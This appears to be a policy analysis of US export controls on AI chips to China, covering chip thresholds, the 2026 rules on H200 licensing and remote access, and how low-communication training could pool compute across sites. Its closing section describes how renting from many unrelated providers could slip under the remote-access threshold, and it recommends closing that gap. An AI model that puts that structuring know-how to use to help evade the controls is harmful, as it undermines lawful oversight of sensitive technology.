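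According to *New export controls on semiconductor and advanced computing related items to China*, a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, a chip was on the list only if it met one of four conditions and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions. A manufacturer could therefore get a chip off the list just by slowing its links. Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of its A100 with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The other key specifications stayed virtually the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The H800, which DeepSeek used, was the equivalent version of the H100.

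A year later the bureau had learned that some chips outside the rule were nearly as good for training AI models as those it restricted. It removed link speed as a criterion in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Nvidia could no longer sell the A800 or H800 to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*.

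The new criteria start from total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives these limits for data-center chips:

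| TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China in the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | license, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | license, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | exporter must notify the bureau first |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | exporter must notify the bureau first |

The density limit is a defense against pooling. Without it, buyers could have replaced each restricted chip with several smaller ones that were just as powerful together. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 must have a density below 3.2 to stay off the list, so it needs an area of about 750 square millimeters (2,400 ÷ 3.2), nearly as much as an H100. A buyer would need about seven of these chips to match the TPP of one H100. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 escape the limits whatever their density, and ten of those would match an H100. The rule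 makes pooling weak chips expensive but doesn't prevent it, and it no longer limits the speed of the links between them.

The 2022 rule also restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, which it defined partly by computing capacity within 41,600 cubic feet (KPMG, 2022). That is about 1,200 cubic meters, the size of a large hall. Several small, separate sites could therefore exceed the capacity limit together without any of them counting as a supercomputer.

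### The rules in December 2026

Two rules from 2026 changed the controls in opposite directions. In January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the normal refusal with a case-by-case decision for some chips exported from the United States to users in China. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include Nvidia's H200. The change followed an announcement by President Trump on December 8, 2025, according to the bureau's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

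Exporters have to meet several conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, sales to China must not delay American orders, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. For each product, the total TPP sent to China may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States. Applicants also have to report the chip's link speed, but there is no maximum.

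The second rule deals with chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover cloud computing. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. A commenter pointed out this gap in response to the 2022 rule, and the bureau agreed in 2023 that it was a concern.

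The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide a significant amount of computing to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already do this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. (The bureau now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.)

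The November rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies' sites there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

| Rule | Main change | Treatment of links |
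|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | restricts advanced chips for China | chip must reach 600 GB/s to be restricted |
| October 2023 | adds performance density, closes the A800 and H800 gap | criterion removed |
| January 2026 | allows case-by-case sales of the H200 and similar chips | exporter reports the speed; no limit |
| November 2026 | restricts remote access from abroad | capacity of linked data centers is added together |

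### Links between sites and links inside a worker

The 2022 criterion concerned the links on the chip itself, which mainly connect it to others in the same building. Low-communication training hardly affects the need for those links, but it greatly reduces the need for links between sites. The difference is easiest to see in an example. Suppose eight sites with 10,000 H100s each train a dense model with 1 trillion parameters, using batches of 63 million tokens, as DeepSeek-V3 did. They merge every 100 steps and send 4 bits per parameter:

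- Computing per step: 6 × 1 trillion × 63 million ≈ 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP.
- Time per step: 80,000 chips at 40% of peak speed perform 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a step takes about 12 seconds.
- Time between merges: 100 steps, or about 20 minutes.
- Message: 1 trillion × 4 bits = 4,000 gigabits.
- Bandwidth: about 3.4 gigabits per second in each direction, if the sites spread the transfer over the whole interval.

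Each site of 10,000 chips would need to send 3.4 gigabits per second to the others. No practical export control could keep a connection of that speed out of a large country, which needs far faster ones for ordinary internet traffic. A single A800, whose links were deliberately slowed, can send 1,600 gigabits per second, nearly 500 times as much as each site would need. Even conventional data parallelism with 16-bit gradients would need about 1,400 gigabits per second per site, a hundredth of the capacity WhiteFiber sells between its two American data centers.

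The model still has to be split across chips within each site, because its parameters, gradients and optimizer values take up 16,000 gigabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s. These chips have to exchange intermediate results at every step, so slower links between them still slow training or force engineers to divide the model differently.

### What eight sites could do together

Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute but not how much they need, and that the companies with the most chips keep their advantage. They therefore expect export controls to remain relevant for the foreseeable future.

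Together, the eight sites have 80,000 H100-equivalents. If training separately between merges makes the run need 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same quality, the sites do the work of about 53,000 H100s in one place (80,000 ÷ 1.5). This is far more than the 10,000 at any one site, but a third less than the same hardware could do in one building.

The loss factor is an assumption. Epoch AI's average for eight workers is 1.5, while experiments by Charles and colleagues imply about 1.25 for a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Companies prefer giant data centers despite the trouble of powering them, which Transformer takes as a sign that the loss is substantial. The last column assumes 100 days of training at 40% of peak speed and gives the compute that a single cluster would need for the same result.

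| Extra compute needed | Equivalent single cluster | Compared with one site | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 64,000 | 6.4 times | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 1.5 times | 53,000 | 5.3 times | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 2 times | 40,000 | 4 times | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 6 times | 13,000 | 1.3 times | 0.5 × 10^26 |

Pooling is worthwhile whenever the number of equal sites is larger than the loss factor. It mostly saves time. One site could reach the same result as all eight by training for 533 days instead of 100, assuming the model fits on its chips. But AI advances so quickly that a model that takes a year and a half to train is likely to be out of date when it is finished.

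Kryś and colleagues are right that pooling adds no chips, but it can still multiply the size of a country's largest training run by five. At a loss factor of 1.5, the pooled run would be a little over a third the size of Grok 4's. If earlier growth continues, the largest company runs of December 2026 would be about 14 to 27 times larger than the pooled run. Pooling on this scale would help a developer get closer to the leading companies but not catch up.

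A country short of chips may also have the simpler option of putting them all in one building. American companies spread their training runs across sites mainly because they can't get enough power in one place. A government that can supply the power and direct where companies install their chips doesn't need low-communication training to combine them. Pooling across sites matters most when chips have to stay apart, for example because they belong to rival companies, arrived in small smuggled lots or are in rented data centers abroad.

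### Scattered, older and domestic chips

A stronger objection to Kryś and colleagues is that pooling could make use of chips that were previously unsuitable for large runs. A buyer might have several generations of Nvidia chips and some chips made in China. Connecting them in one conventional cluster is difficult because they differ in speed, memory and software. In DiLoCo, each worker can consist of one kind of chip running its own software, and the workers only need to exchange compatible parameters.

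Suppose four of the eight sites have older chips that run at half the speed. The four faster sites have 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the older ones add 20,000. The conversion from loss to compute for a 2.4-billion-parameter model implies that four workers need about 6% more compute than a single cluster, and eight need about 25% more. The faster sites alone are then equivalent to a single cluster of about 38,000 H100s, and all eight sites to one of 48,000. Including the older sites adds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, only half of their capacity. This assumes that the difference in speed causes no further loss of efficiency.

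The evidence for mixing chips on this scale is limited. Google's successful test combined only two generations of its own chips, which were similar in speed. A training run that mixed Nvidia and Chinese chips would also have to handle differences in number formats and rounding.

The same 80,000 chips would be much less useful if they were divided among 800 sites of 100 each instead of eight large ones. Existing measurements suggest that with plain DiLoCo, this would reduce their effective computing power by a factor of at least 6, to the equivalent of 13,000 chips or fewer, though better merging methods could raise that number.

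Public evidence from China doesn't settle how well pooling works there. DeepSeek trained V3 on a single cluster. Researchers at China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, helped develop DiLoCoX, but the team tested it only with simulated slow links inside one cluster. Neither run shows how efficient training would be across real Chinese sites or on chips from different makers.

The number of chips available to pool is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s, so any estimate of China's total compute that includes them could be off by hundreds of thousands of H100s. Even 1 million would be only about 6% of Epoch AI's worldwide count for the end of 2025.

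If a country had 1 million H100-equivalents and its largest site held about 2% of them (roughly the largest data center's share of the world's chips), that site would have about 20,000. As a rough estimate, pooling ten such sites with a loss factor of 1.5 would do the work of 133,000 chips, less than half as many as the world's largest data center already had.

Reinforcement learning is a more promising use for older or domestic chips. The machines that generate attempts work independently, so the penalty for adding workers does not apply. At INTELLECT-2's 4.5-to-1 ratio of generation to training compute, a developer training on 10,000 good chips could also use weaker chips with the combined power of 45,000 good ones. The developer would still have to ensure that the different chips calculate nearly the same probabilities, because the trainer uses those probabilities to decide how much to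 change the model.

### Three aims of export controls

How much pooling weakens export controls depends on what the government wants them to achieve.

| Aim | What limits the country | Effect of pooling in the eight-site example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest training run small | chips that can work on one model | rises from 10,000 to about 53,000 |
| Keep total national compute low | number and speed of all chips | stays at 80,000 |
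| Limit the use of finished models | chips available to run them | stays at 80,000, minus those busy training |

Pooling mainly affects the first aim. Total compute also determines how many experiments researchers can run and how many different models a country can train. A pooled run uses more of that compute than a centralized one. Pooling helps very little with running finished models, because each server or small group of servers can answer users independently. All 80,000 chips could do this without links between sites, but not while they are training a model.

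The American rules pursue all three aims. The 2023 rule mentions chips that could train frontier models, and the November 2026 rule covers both training and running advanced models. The 50% limit in the January 2026 rule applies to the total sold. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, for example, up to 200,000 could go to China, provided the bureau approved the licenses. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so this would be two and a half times the hardware in the eight-site example, and the buyer could put it all in one place. Licensing decisions therefore affect China's capacity more than improvements in low-communication training do.

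### Controls on links, memory and remote access

Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on networking equipment inside a node (a group of closely linked chips) and on the bandwidth and latency of the chips' memory. Low-communication training still needs both, which makes them better targets than the connections between sites.

The experience of 2022 shows the risk of relying on link speed alone. Nvidia got around the limit with a small change to its chips, and DeepSeek's engineers trained a strong model on the modified chips, which suggests that scarcity makes developers more efficient. A limit on links would work better alongside the limits on processing. For example, it could make it harder to combine ten chips that each have a TPP just below 1,600. It would have to target links on AI chips and the switches that connect them, since every data center uses general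 networking equipment.

Memory bandwidth matters most for generating text, because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each new token. If a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, a chip with the January rule's maximum of 6,500 gigabytes per second could fetch the parameters about 100 times per second, which limits a single answer to roughly 100 tokens per second. Halving the bandwidth halves that speed, although the chip can still work on many answers at once.

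A memory limit would therefore slow both the use of finished models and the generation of attempts in reinforcement learning, the easiest kinds of work to spread over many sites. Buyers could partly avoid the limit by splitting a model between two chips, so that each fetches only half the parameters. This works well only if the chips have fast links, so limits on memory and link speed are more effective together. Fast memory can also account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, according to Kryś and colleagues. The United States already lists high-bandwidth memory as a controlled item, but the new remote-access control leaves it out, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

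Pooling poses the most direct problem for export controls through remote access. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Low-communication training would let a Chinese developer combine several of these data centers with each other or with chips in China.

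The November rule partly addresses this. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a data center, or a group of linked data centers, gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each, which could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. This is five times the compute used for Covenant-72B but a quarter of the EU's training threshold. Because the rule counts linked sites together, a single cloud company can't avoid it by dividing a large order among its own linked buildings.

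The rule is less clear when a customer rents from unrelated companies. It defines linked data centers as facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Twenty separate providers might not meet this definition, even if the customer's software merged their models every 20 minutes. If each provider supplied 700 H100s, the customer would have 14,000. Even if half of the compute were wasted, the customer could do the work of 7,000 chips in one place, or about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

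This is the compute structuring that worries Kryś and colleagues, and each provider might honestly believe that its customer was below the limit. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way capacity is added up as key issues to raise. The most useful change would be to count everything a customer and its parent company rent from all providers. To enforce that, the bureau would need providers to report large Chinese customers even when a customer rents less than 12 million TPP from each provider.
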